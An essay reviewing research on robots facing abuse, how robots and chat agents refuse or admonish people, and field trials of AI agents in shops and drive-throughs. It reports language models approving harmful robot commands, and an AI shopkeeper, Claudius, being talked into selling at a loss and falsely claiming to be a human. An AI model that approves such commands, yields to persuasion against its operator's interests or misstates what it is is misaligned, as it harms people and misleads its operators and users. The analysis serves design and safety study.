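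Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. The Yale team counted both strong interventions, such as saying "Don't do that" or physically interrupting the abuse, and weak ones, such as comforting the robot afterwards. Yale Daily News reports that some people changed how the group did the task to keep the robot from making another mistake. But participants did not report more empathy or see the abuse as worse when the other robots looked sad. They may have intervened more because a researcher also remarked that the robots "looked sad for him", which could have signalled that it was acceptable to object. If so, the robots' own behaviour mattered less than it seems.

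Thirteen participants gave reasons for not stepping in. Six thought the robots had no feelings or the abuse would not break anything, five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the man, and two worried about disrupting the task. In an earlier version of the experiment, the robot accidentally destroyed something the group had built, and one participant joined in the abuse. A robot may therefore get little help from someone whose belongings it has just damaged.

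Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both experiments, told IEEE Spectrum that it is better for a mistreated robot to express sadness and shut down for a few seconds than to react more emotionally or not at all. The 2018 experiment is evidence that this response makes witnesses uncomfortable, but not that it gets more of them to act. The Yale experiment didn't test whether shutting down helped, because the yellow robot shut down in both conditions.

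Neither experiment took place in public, where stepping in may be riskier. Tan and colleagues note that their participants were in no danger from the man, and the robot was a toy that anyone could pick up. Challenging a stranger who is kicking a 35-kilogram delivery robot takes more courage and can backfire. In Manhattan, a man pulled over a robotic bin just after somebody told him they loved the robots. It would be safer for a robot to ask witnesses to call staff, or to help it up once the abuser has gone, which most people in the 2018 experiment were willing to do.

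### Appearance and apparent mind

A robot's looks and behaviour can suggest that it has a mind, which might make people reluctant to abuse it. In *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, Keijsers and Bartneck (2018) measured how much people verbally abused a virtual robot. They varied how human-like it was and whether they first primed participants to dehumanise others. People who attributed less of a mind to the robot abused it more. But the abuse could have led them to see less of a mind in it, because someone who has just insulted a robot has a motive to decide that it has no mind. The experiment also covered only insults to an on-screen character, so it can't show whether the same people would push over a physical robot.

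Making a robot seem intelligent may not make children less likely to obstruct it. In the anger experiment, children rated the scolding robot as more intelligent than the furious and quiet ones, but did not block it significantly less than either. Nishiwaki and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which young adults were less willing to destroy a robot that seemed intelligent. They suggest that the difference may be due to the participants' ages or to the act itself, since blocking a robot does it no lasting harm.

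Other experiments measure how people feel when they see someone else abuse a robot. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* and *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* both report on 201 adults who watched clips of a spider-like, a two-legged and a humanoid robot being abused. The two papers also give the same average age, numbers of men and women, and average anger score, so they almost certainly describe the same experiment and should count as one result.

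Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (an average of 4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than about the spider (3.04). Only the two-legged robot produced clearly more guilt than the spider. Viewers also found it the eeriest, and software analysing their faces through webcams detected the most anger in people watching it. An unsettling appearance therefore didn't stop people from sympathising. Many who saw the spider treated the abuse as property damage, while those who saw the other robots talked about bullying and what sort of person would do this.

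*Whether We Care, How We Reason* also compared people by how strongly they prioritized care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity. Those who did so more strongly were more willing to be physically close to the robots, but these moral priorities did not change how the robot's type affected people's anger. So people with different values might all sympathize more with a robot that has a more human-like body.

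These results are hard to attribute to human likeness because the clips differed in how violent they were. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* also describes the third robot inconsistently, calling it fully humanoid when describing the experiment but animal-like and four-legged when discussing viewers' comments, many of which compared it to a mistreated animal. Viewers may have been responding to vulnerability, or to movements that looked alive, more than to a human shape.

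The paper still recommends human-like features for robots in places where abuse is likely. That goes beyond the evidence, because viewers watched recordings at home and had no chance to intervene. People who feel that abuse is wrong may not act to stop it. In *Can Robots Be Bullied?* (Sanoubari, Young and colleagues, 2021), most participants described bullying as wrong for both robots and humans, but they were less willing to intervene for a robot.

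Guilt may not stop the abuser either. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments in which Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University asked people to shake a robot violently. Participants were more likely to feel guilty if the robot made a crying sound or widened its eyes, and the article suggests that hitchBOT, the hitchhiking robot, might have fared better if it had begged for mercy. But Wieringa's participants shook the robot at a researcher's request, unlike people who choose to attack one in the street.

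## Experiments and trials on refusing and admonishing

The people in Wieringa's experiments shook a robot because a researcher told them to. Robots also receive instructions they should refuse, and *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) lists several. A blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go when it isn't safe. A passenger orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. A patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. Operators may also want a robot to admonish people, that is, tell them to stop or correct something they are doing, such as jumping a queue.

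### What makes a refusal safe

After a robot refuses an instruction, it is still there and the person still wants something. So to refuse safely, the robot has to reach a physically safe state, explain enough for the person to understand, offer an alternative or refer them to a human, and avoid provoking them into doing something worse.

Standing still is the usual default, but whether it is safe depends on where the robot is. A robot guide dog that refuses to go should stay where it is at the kerb, but halfway across the road it has to get its owner to one side. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres wide that stops in the middle leaves 45 centimetres on each side. Most walkers can squeeze past, but someone in a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide has to turn back or go into the road. Stopping at one edge instead leaves a single gap of 90 centimetres. The robot should therefore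 move out of the way before it stops, unless someone is touching it or standing in its path, and it should avoid stopping on a dropped kerb or in a doorway.

A bare refusal can also leave a hazard in place. In another example from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a cleaning robot refuses to mop up a spill because a different robot is scheduled to clean that floor later. The reason is sound, but somebody could slip in the meantime. The robot could keep to its schedule and still alert the other robot or a member of staff.

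*When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse, separates sympathy from practical help. In one scene, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either lifts it anyway, says it is worried that this is unsafe, or says it can't lift the crate safely but can fetch a dolly. People rate each response for qualities such as appropriateness, safety, trust and empathy. The dolly response is the best model for a public robot because the supervisor still needs the crate moved. In a station or a mall, the robot can often offer similar help by calling the help desk.

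### Deciding whether to obey

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) sets out five conditions an instruction must meet before a robot accepts it. Suppose a man in a shopping mall points at a girl of about six and tells a guide robot to follow her. The robot doesn't know him and is showing another visitor to a shop. The table applies each condition to his request and shows what the robot would say if it gave only that reason for refusing.

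| Condition | Does the request meet it? | Refusal on this ground alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: does the robot know how? | Yes, it can track and follow people | "I don't know how to do that." |
| Ability: is it physically able to? | Yes, unless the girl takes the stairs | "I can't use the stairs." |
| Priority and timing: can it do so now? | No, it is guiding someone else | "I'm busy at the moment." |
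| Role: does it owe this person obedience? | No, he is a stranger | "I can't take that instruction from you." |
| Permissibility: would it break a rule or cause harm? | It could help a stranger to track a child | "I don't follow children for other people." |

Suppose a man asks a robot to follow a child. The robot has three reasons to refuse, because it is busy, the task is outside its role, and the task isn't permissible. The reason it gives affects whether he asks again. If it says that it is busy, he may come back in ten minutes, but if it says that it doesn't follow children for other people, he knows that asking again is pointless.

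He may also be the girl's father and have just lost sight of her. The robot can't check this, but it can tell him that it will call security about a lost child, and then do so. This helps a father more than having the robot follow his daughter would, and it also brings a man with bad intentions to a guard's attention.

Briggs and Scheutz built the conditions into software that first checks whether the person has given an instruction, then whether the robot has a plan for carrying it out. If it has no plan, the robot says that it doesn't know how. If it has one, the software checks role and permissibility before starting the action and reporting any failure that the sensors detect. A robot with no plan for following people would therefore tell the man that it didn't know how, as if the request were otherwise fine. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, argue that a robot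 should appeal to morality even when it has a more immediate excuse, because otherwise it implicitly condones the request.

Under the rule for role and permissibility, the robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and has no permission to leave the goal undone. It always has that permission when the goal might harm someone, including the robot itself. Obligations depend on the role of the person giving the instruction. A supervisor can give ordinary instructions, and an administrator can also give certain reserved ones.

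Under these rules, a robot has no obligations to strangers. That protects the girl, but it also lets the robot ignore a wheelchair user who asks it to move aside. A robot in public needs a further role for passers-by, with a short list of things anyone may ask it to do, such as stop, make room, give directions and call for help. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues give examples of the opposite mistake, in which robots comply with requests they should refuse. One robot follows a random person in the street who says "Please follow me." Another leaves the common room of a care home, where it is supposed to be on duty, because a resident asks for help elsewhere.

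In Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands on a desk and a person tells it to walk forward. Its sonar finds no surface ahead, so it refuses and explains that there is no support. The person repeats the command, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and it walks. The explanation works well because it gives the person the information needed to solve the problem. But the robot takes the promise on trust, which is reasonable with a known supervisor and unwise with a passer-by. The demonstration was a proof of concept, and Briggs and Scheutz say the system still needs systematic testing with people.

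### How blunt a refusal should be

A robot's refusal can change what people do. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, which Briggs and colleagues summarise, participants told a robot to knock down towers of coloured drink cans. When they chose the red tower, which they had just seen the robot finish building, the robot protested, and if they insisted, it acted distressed. Nearly all the participants who met the protest early on sent the robot to another tower, though many later returned to the red one and repeated the order. The robot ran out of protests after three repeated requests, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task before then. Researchers found a similar effect with other robot bodies and with written protests. A hidden person controlled the robot, so the experiment tested only the effect of refusing, not software that decides when to refuse.

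Jackson and colleagues used politeness theory to study the wording of refusals. In this theory, a "face threat" is anything that damages the image a person wants others to have of them. The researchers hypothesized that the face threat in a refusal should match the seriousness of the request.

In one experiment, 58 people recruited online watched videos of a humanoid robot teaching two students to play the board game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either for a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replies with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"), with similar wording for the hint. Participants watched all four combinations of request and reply, and rated the harshness of each reply on a scale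 whose midpoint meant "just right".

Viewers found the question about right for the hint and the rebuke about right for the wallet. The evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint was overwhelming, as the data fit this conclusion almost 89,000 times better than the alternative (a ratio called the Bayes factor). The evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet was weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.7. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint. Jackson and colleagues conclude that, when in doubt, a robot should choose the milder refusal.

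This is sensible advice for robots that meet untrained users, many of whom will ask for something improper without realising it. But the participants only watched a staged scene, so the experiment didn't measure whether a rebuked person gives up, argues or hits the robot. They also rated the robot as both too polite and too direct before it had refused anything, which makes those two scales hard to interpret.

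Briggs and colleagues suggest three reasons to adjust the wording further, though none comes from an experiment on refusals. They expect that a refusal must be brief to work when time is short, and direct when someone could get hurt. A person reaching towards a moving robot arm needs to hear "Stop", and the explanation can follow. They also expect people to take a mild refusal better when others are watching, because a public rebuke embarrasses them more. Somebody is usually watching in a mall or a station, which is another reason to refuse mildly there.

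A follow-up with 118 participants varied the apparent gender of the robot and of the person giving the command. After a strong refusal, male participants liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting robot less. Viewers also thought the robot was too polite when it refused a man. Choosing a male voice or being blunter with men because of these results would build a prejudice into the robot. Using the same wording for everybody is fairer and doesn't require the robot to guess anyone's gender.

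### When a question sounds like consent

Robots often ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. If somebody says "Bring me that phone" and there are two phones on the bench, a well-designed robot will ask which one. But if both phones belong to a stranger, asking which one suggests that the robot is willing to take one.

Briggs and colleagues cite research by Williams and Jackson suggesting that when a robot asks for clarification of an improper command it should have refused, it can have a bad influence on the person who gave the command and on anyone watching. Even a harmless-sounding question may shift people's judgement of whether the act is permissible. Briggs and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, but they think it justifies caution about any reply short of a refusal, including pretending to agree and then doing nothing.

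In the wallet experiment, however, the robot's reply did not change how permissible viewers thought it was to look in the wallet, even when the reply was a question. Jackson and colleagues suspect that this is because neither reply implied that the robot would eventually comply. "Are you sure that you should be asking me?" signals disapproval, unlike "Which phone?", which suggests that the robot is ready to comply.

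Robots can avoid the problem by checking whether an instruction is permissible before asking for clarification. If every possible meaning of the instruction is wrong, the robot should decline, for example by saying, "I can't take other people's phones. Have you lost yours?" If one of the phones belongs to the speaker, the robot can offer to fetch that one. This order also helps people who expressed themselves badly, because they find out at once what the robot thought they meant.

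### What witnesses see

A robot's reply to abuse may matter as much to witnesses as to the abuser. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues showed each of 417 people one of four 11-second videos. In each video, a man shoves a victim against a table, then suffocates them with a plastic bag and with a rope. The victim is a man, a woman, or a small humanoid robot styled as male or female.

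Viewers found the videos of abuse distressing, though less so when the victim was a robot. They were more distressed when the victim, human or robot, looked female. People who had experienced psychological aggression in the past year tended to react more strongly. The participants were mostly young adults from one Texas university, so the size of these effects could differ elsewhere. Still, abuse of a robot in a station concourse may upset passengers, some of them badly, whether or not the robot has feelings.

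Garcia Goo and colleagues argue that robots should respond to abuse in a way that limits witnesses' distress and can't be mistaken for approval. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the victims stayed silent in all four videos. A reply could make things worse for witnesses if it looks like suffering, as the toy robot's sad shutdown did in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. A plain request such as "Please stop, I'm calling a member of staff" would show disapproval without acting out pain, but nobody has compared it with silence in front of real witnesses.

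### Admonishing robots in a shop and a queue

Field trials offer better evidence on robots that correct people. Edirisinghe's doctoral thesis at Kyoto University, *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (2024), describes two in detail. Takayuki Kanda, who co-authored the mall studies of children, sat on the thesis committee, and the trials used robots from the same Robovie family as those studies.

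In the first trial, a 120-centimetre robot worked in a football souvenir shop for 13 days in late 2020. It led customers to products and asked anyone without a face mask to put one on. Three staff members had told the researchers that they disliked telling customers off. When someone worried them, they greeted the person or tidied a nearby shelf to keep watch. The researchers derived three design principles from these interviews and their own tests.

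The first principle was that the robot should seem friendly, so it spent most of its time roaming the shop, greeting customers and offering to guide them. The second was that it should never admonish anyone by mistake, so a human operator confirmed each case before the robot admonished anyone. The third was to phrase the admonishment as a polite request. People who tried a prototype found "Please put on a mask" harsh, and the final version asked, "Would you please put on a mask?" The robot asked at most three times. If the person complied, it thanked them and bowed. If not, it went back to roaming the shop.

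The robot admonished only four people in almost 27 hours. Three complied, including a boy whose mother put the mask on him after a second request. The fourth, a preschool-age girl, walked away. The researchers couldn't interview any of the four, but they interviewed 30 customers who had used the guiding service. Of these, 27 accepted the idea of a robot admonishing people. Several said they would take offence less easily because a robot has no feelings behind its words. But these customers were already following the rule, and nobody had admonished them.

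The second principle turned out to be essential. The software judged 152 of 179 people correctly. Only four people had no mask, so at least 23 of its 27 errors concerned people who were wearing one. Acting on the software's judgments alone, the robot could have admonished more than 20 customers for nothing and at most four with good reason. Wherever misconduct is rare, even fairly accurate software will produce more mistaken admonishments than justified ones.

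The second trial included far more admonishments than the first. A robot in a security guard's uniform managed the queue for a train ride at a children's event, serving 2,486 visitors over ten days in spring 2022. The researchers had watched a professional guard and four novices do the job. The professional stood where the next person should stand, then gave up the spot and pointed to it as each newcomer arrived. The robot copied this, which presumably prevented some mistakes it would otherwise have had to correct. It spent only 2% of its time admonishing people, either for failing to move up or for waiting in the queue area without lining up.

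The software flagged 101 cases of misconduct, and the operator rejected 39 as false. The robot admonished people in the other 62. The researchers later set aside eight of these, for example because the visitors had already corrected themselves or the operator had misjudged them. In 52 of the remaining 54 cases, visitors did as the robot asked, sometimes only after a second or third request. In the other two, they ignored it and a member of staff had to step in. No one argued with the robot or attacked it.

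All six admonished visitors who gave interviews had obeyed the robot, four of them because they realised they had made a mistake. Two found a robot's correction easier to accept than a person's. Another found it more uncomfortable because the robot's next words were unpredictable. Of the 73 visitors who only imagined being admonished, 43 thought they would find it easier to accept from a robot.

A 96% compliance rate is remarkable given that children in Osaka would not step aside for a Robovie, but the requests were very different. Most people in the queue were families who wanted to get on the train, so lining up properly was in their interest. Parents were present, and several visitors said they would obey to set an example for their children. Staff and researchers also stood nearby. The trial did not compare the robot with a sign, a human guard or a robot without a uniform, so the uniform's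 effect is unknown. One visitor predicted that people who misbehave on purpose would dismiss the robot's words as nagging.

A third trial in the thesis tested a way to avoid admonishment. For 11 days, a robot in a hat shop made friendly remarks about what customers were doing, so that anyone tempted to misbehave would know it had noticed them. Many customers liked it, but the trial couldn't establish whether it prevented any misconduct. Some people may also object to friendly remarks being used as a form of surveillance.

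### Rules that people do not accept

The robot in the church also enforced a rule, with a worse result. Blair and colleagues had agreed with the people they consulted that the robot would end a conversation if a visitor repeatedly strayed from questions about the building. When it ended a conversation with one group, a member called it "a whore". The robot's synthetic voice had feminine features, which may have influenced the choice of insult. This was one incident, and the group had already been drifting further off topic, so ending the conversation may not have caused the abuse.

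The Kyoto trials are still a useful comparison because the reasons for their rules were clear. Everybody in Japan in 2020 knew about masks, and the purpose of a queue is obvious. Visitors to the church had no obvious reason to think that a talking head would discuss only the building. In the thesis, Edirisinghe cites research on reactance, the unpleasant state people feel when somebody threatens their freedom, which is stronger when a demand seems illegitimate. Edirisinghe warns that a robot that admonished people for something more debatable, such as being noisy in a shop, would probably meet more resistance.

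A church robot could therefore say at the start what it can talk about, steer the first off-topic question back to the building, and give a reason before it ends the conversation. It could finish with "I can only talk about the church, but the volunteer at the desk may be able to help." Visitors might still insult it, but anyone with a real question would know where to go. Chatbots that end conversations face a similar choice with far more users.

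Compliance in a queue is also weak evidence that a robot can control an aggressive person. In *Robots as Hosts in Autonomous Buses*, Axelsson, Vaddadi and colleagues (2025) took passengers on short rides near Stockholm with either a robot head or a voice in the ceiling as host. In interviews, passengers doubted that the robot would have any authority over an aggressive passenger or in an accident, and they felt more secure with a human operator. These incidents were hypothetical, but the passengers' doubt could make a robot's commands less effective. On a bus without staff, the robot's most useful response to a threatening passenger is probably to connect the others to a person who can stop the vehicle or send help.

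### Whether language models refuse harmful commands

All these designs depend on the robot recognising a request it should refuse. Many newer robots rely at least partly on a large language model for that judgement. The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025) describes how Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues tested such models. They gave the models everyday settings, such as helping someone in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home, and instructions that involved physical harm, abuse or breaking the law. They based the harmful tasks partly on FBI reports about technology-based abuse, such as stalking.

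Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. People who rely on these aids compare this to breaking a leg. Several models rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife or photograph someone in a shower without consent. Hundt and Azeem's team calls for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine, and says a language model should not be the only system controlling a physical robot.

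One likely source of failure is that "feasible" covers only what Briggs and Scheutz call ability, not permissibility. Whether a robot should take away a crutch also depends on who asks, so a model can't decide from the action alone. If the owner has just sat down and asks the robot to lean the crutch against the wall, the robot should help. If somebody else asks, it should check with the owner.

These tests measured what the models approve, and a finished robot may have other safeguards between the model and the motors. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may refuse more of these commands, but the tests would have to be repeated to find out.

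*When Robots Say No* compares trained agents with simple fixed rules, including one that carries out every command, which shows how much harm blind obedience would do. The harm from refusing too much also needs measuring, because a robot that refused everything would pass any test made up only of harmful commands. Suppose one request in 1,000 to a station robot is harmful, and the robot refuses it but also refuses 2% of the harmless ones. It then refuses about 20 harmless requests for each harmful one. Untrained users and children would probably be wrongly refused more often than other people, because they are more likely to phrase requests oddly.

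Briggs and colleagues, writing when GPT-3 was current, warned against letting language models compose refusals, because these models generate fluent text without any explicit account of how a person will take it. Today's models are far more tactful, but an operator still can't check in advance every sentence a model might produce. For the few refusals that matter most, such as those involving children, weapons or mobility aids, the operator could let the model interpret the request and have the robot answer with a sentence that people have already tested.

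## Conversation logs and live trials of talking agents

Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri answered abuse with a small set of stock replies years before language models could compose a refusal. The abuse they receive is verbal rather than physical, so logs record it word for word. Companies have since used talking agents to run a small shop and to take orders at hundreds of drive-through restaurants. Customers also tease these agents, haggle with them and try to get past them to a human.

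### How much abuse talking agents receive

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, searched 600,000 conversations with customers in the United States for abusive keywords. They found abuse in about 5% of the material, most of it sexually explicit, and cite earlier studies that found 11% and 30%. A keyword search misses insults made of ordinary words and counts swearing at a fault as abuse.

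In *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), eight gender studies students rated 6,837 messages drawn from three very different systems. They produced 20,710 ratings, with at least three for each message. They could see the preceding exchange, and the scale ran from 1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (inciting hatred, violence or discrimination).

| System | What it did | Messages | Ratings below 0 |
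|---|---|---|---|
| Alana v2 | Chatted with Alexa users, 2017–18 | 2,652 | 27.2% |
| CarbonBot | Sold carbon offsets on Facebook Messenger, 2019–20 | 1,515 | 6.7% |
| ELIZA | Imitated a psychotherapist on a website, 2002–07 | 2,670 | 21.2% |

The figures for Alana and ELIZA are too high to use as rates of abuse, because the researchers deliberately included many conversations with swear words and hate terms. They rated every CarbonBot message, so its figure of 6.7% abusive messages is the only one that describes a complete set of logs.

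Users aimed 92% of the abuse at the system itself. About 40% of the abuse was sexual harassment, 19% was sexist and 12% attacked the system's intelligence. Alana, which had a female name and voice, received more sexual harassment and sexism than the other two systems. But the three systems also differed in purpose, users and the years they ran, so the name and voice may not be the reason.

The students agreed fairly well on whether a message was abusive, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 (on the same scale as kappa), but less well on how severe it was (0.46). They disagreed about expressions such as "wtf", which might show frustration rather than abuse. The detection software the researchers tried scored below 90% on F1, a measure lowered by both missed abuse and false alarms.

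Many insults are also complaints. The students assigned the mildest category of abuse to 53% of the attacks on a system's intelligence, compared with 37% of the sexual harassment. Cercas Curry and colleagues suspect that the abuse comes partly from the gap between what these systems seem able to do and what they can do. If somebody types "Are you stupid? I asked for the Leeds train," the best reply is to give the time of the train.

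### What to say to an abusive user

Cercas Curry and Rieser first studied how assistants reply to sexual harassment in 2018. They used 35 abusive prompts and found that the assistants did not adapt their replies enough to the type of harassment. For the 2019 study, they condensed the abuse in their logs into 109 typical prompts. They sent these to Alexa, Siri, Google Home, Cortana and 13 other chatbots, including five built for sexual chat, and collected 2,441 replies. Few systems changed their answer when the abuse continued.

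The commercial assistants mostly played along, joked or replied that they didn't know. Cortana refused politely 17% of the time and Alexa only 2%. Yet when Cercas Curry and Rieser asked 472 online workers how acceptable each kind of reply would be in a workplace, polite refusal scored highest. On a scale from 0 to 1, a polite refusal such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer" averaged 0.48, silence 0.45, telling the user off 0.42, and flirting and insulting the user back 0.34 each.

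The best-rated reply also depended on the type of abuse and the rater's age. After a demand for sex, dodging the question scored slightly higher than refusing (0.48 to 0.47). People under 35 rated jokes among the best three replies, while those aged 45 and over rated them worst. Only 190 raters gave usable information about their age, so the exact rankings by age are uncertain. Still, people of all ages will hear an agent in a station concourse, which is a good reason for it not to answer abuse with jokes.

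The raters judged other people's conversations, so their scores show which reply is least likely to embarrass an operator, but not which one stops the abuse. Hyojin Chin and Mun Yong Yi came closer to testing that in 2019, when they had people abuse agents that avoided the subject, showed empathy or counterattacked, and recorded how the people felt. They hoped that an emotion such as guilt would eventually discourage abuse. In 2020, Chin and colleagues tested the same three styles with 98 people, who felt less angry and more guilty after the empathetic replies than after the other two.

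Cercas Curry and Rieser object that Chin and Yi's participants were not real abusers, because the researchers had told them to abuse the agent. Participants in the 2020 experiment were also told to do so. Someone who insults a machine on request has no grievance against it and may feel guilty more easily. Empathy is still a sensible first response in public, because many people who swear at a machine do so just after it has failed them. A reply such as "Sorry, that's taking too long. Which platform do you need?" suits a frustrated traveller, and a malicious person would find little to enjoy in it.

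Newer agents that use language models can write a new reply to each message and change their approach if the abuse continues. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes conversations in which Claude models repeatedly refused harmful requests and tried to steer the user towards something productive. This resembles the polite refusal that the raters preferred in 2019, but adds an offer of help.

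### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products. The company instructs the models to do this only as a last resort, when several attempts at redirection have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks them to. They must not end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

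When Claude ends a conversation, users can't send new messages in it, but they can start another one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so they don't lose a long piece of work because of one bad exchange. The rest of their account works as before.

Anthropic let Claude end harmful conversations mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but considers this an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could, and showed "a pattern of apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content. This behaviour is weak evidence of feeling, because training a model to avoid harmful tasks could produce it in a system that feels nothing, but such an easy precaution doesn't need strong evidence to justify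 it.

Claude seems to end abusive conversations as rarely as Anthropic intended. A reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke it into ending a chat, but it kept talking (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment in 2025, and its availability has varied between products since then. hugobowne's *Section 5*, which summarizes Anthropic's April 2026 model assessment, lists the lack of such a tool in Claude Code, the company's programming product, among the model's most consistent concerns. Sherwood News quotes a finding that Claude Mythos "wishes to be able to end interactions with abusive users" and concludes that it can't. That doesn't follow, since the model may have wanted to keep the ability or have it in more products.

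Other arguments for leaving don't depend on the agent's welfare. Some people abuse machines to get a reaction, as many of the children in the Osaka mall did, and ending the conversation stops the reactions. It also frees a public terminal for the next person. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite a UNESCO report that warns that submissive or flirtatious replies from female-sounding assistants reinforce the idea that women are subservient. Leaving avoids reinforcing that idea, although a firm refusal does too.

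The main argument against leaving is that the agent may abandon someone who needs it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users are abusive, and software flags 90% of them but also 5% of everyone else. An agent that left at the first flag would leave 45 abusers and about 48 other people. If it waited for three flags, and the software's errors were independent, it would leave about 36 abusers and almost nobody else. Real errors are not independent, because the software may repeatedly flag someone who swears out of habit or whose accent it mishears. The attempts at redirection therefore matter because they give the person a chance to show what they want.

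When an agent ends a chat, a user at home can open another or search the web, but someone at an unstaffed station at midnight may have only the help point. Leaving can also make people angrier, as it may have done in the church. A public agent could get most of the benefit of leaving by ignoring insults while still responding to practical questions and requests for a human.

It would not satisfy people worried about the model's welfare, because the model would still have to process the abuse. The operator could meet that concern by replacing the conversation with a simple menu that has buttons for train times, emergencies and staff. The menu needs no language model, and the person can still get help.

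### A shop with mischievous customers

The customers of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office were friendly but still caused it to lose money. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop, which consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose the stock, set the prices and stay solvent. This first trial lasted a month, according to The Decoder.

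In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes some of the model's instructions, which told it to make a profit, warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and gave rough limits on how much of each product to order. The model could take notes, search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the company's messaging system.

Claudius lost money over time. Anthropic reports that mischievous employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Such a claim would be a serious fault in a public agent, because people need to know whether they are talking to a member of staff.

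The instruction to make a profit failed because the model had to weigh it against whatever a customer asked for. The bankruptcy rule was firmer, but it limited only the total loss, not the loss on each sale. Suppose the shop has $1,000 and buys cubes for $100 each. If customers talk the price down to $80, the shop loses $20 on every cube and runs out of money after selling 50. Checkout software that rejected any price below cost would block the first of these sales, however persuasive the customer was.

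For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used a newer model and added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. The weeks of losses mostly ended, according to The Decoder. But IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so nobody can tell how much the manager contributed.

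A second AI is also a less reliable check if both agents run on similar models, because an argument that persuades the shopkeeper may persuade the manager too, especially if the shopkeeper passes it on. A person's approval is slower, but a shop needs it only for unusual decisions, such as a large discount or an order for something it has never stocked.

The customers all worked for an AI company and knew they were part of an experiment, so they probably pushed harder than ordinary shoppers would. They also had less to gain, since their employer owned the shop. If shoppers discovered that an agent in a mall would sell below cost, they could do much more damage, because the news would spread to people who wanted the goods.

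### Ordering food from a machine

An AI order-taker at a drive-through has a much narrower job than Claudius, because it works from a menu with fixed prices. *Conversational AI Agents in Drive-Thrus*, by de Jong, Min and Lai, studies Google's version at two American restaurant chains. Between November 2023 and December 2024, the three researchers, who all work for Google, visited three restaurants, listened to orders, and interviewed 47 customers and 18 employees. Crew members heard every order through their headsets and could take over at any time by speaking.

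Most customers liked the system, including many whose orders an employee had to take over. They were annoyed when they had to start again after the handover. Regular customers had learned to name one item at a time and pause after each. Two of the restaurants displayed instructions, but the signs were away from the order screen, and customers needed the instructions at the screen.

The screen told customers they could ask for a crew member, but not that one was already listening. de Jong and colleagues suggest that the omission may have encouraged some people to test the system by ordering things the restaurant didn't sell. If so, a notice that a crew member is listening would discourage pranks without threatening anyone, though the researchers didn't try one.

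In the best-known prank, a customer asked Taco Bell's drive-through AI for 18,000 cups of water. Accounts of what happened next differ. eWeek's *Taco Bell Scales Back AI Plans as Drive-Through Tech Faces Problems* (2025) reports that the order appears to have crashed the system. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) lists it among orders that the AI accepted but no human would. But IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* describes a video in which the customer reaches an employee almost instantly. BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* says the order failed and an employee took over.

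The restaurant therefore probably never came close to pouring the water. IBTimes UK credits the software, which it believes hands over any request outside its normal range, but an employee who was listening could equally have cut in. Either way, the limit held because it didn't depend on whether the customer could persuade the order-taker. In the office shop, by contrast, customers were trying to persuade the same model that set the prices.

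Customers learned to trigger the handover on purpose. In July 2026, Bjella's *Man Goes To Wendy's. Then He Orders 10,000 Cups Of Water* presented the same trick as a way to get straight to an employee at another chain. A customer who places an order like this may just want to talk to a person, even if it looks like sabotage in a log. If an absurd order works faster than a polite request, more people will place absurd orders. Restaurants can remove the incentive by connecting anyone who asks for an employee just as quickly.

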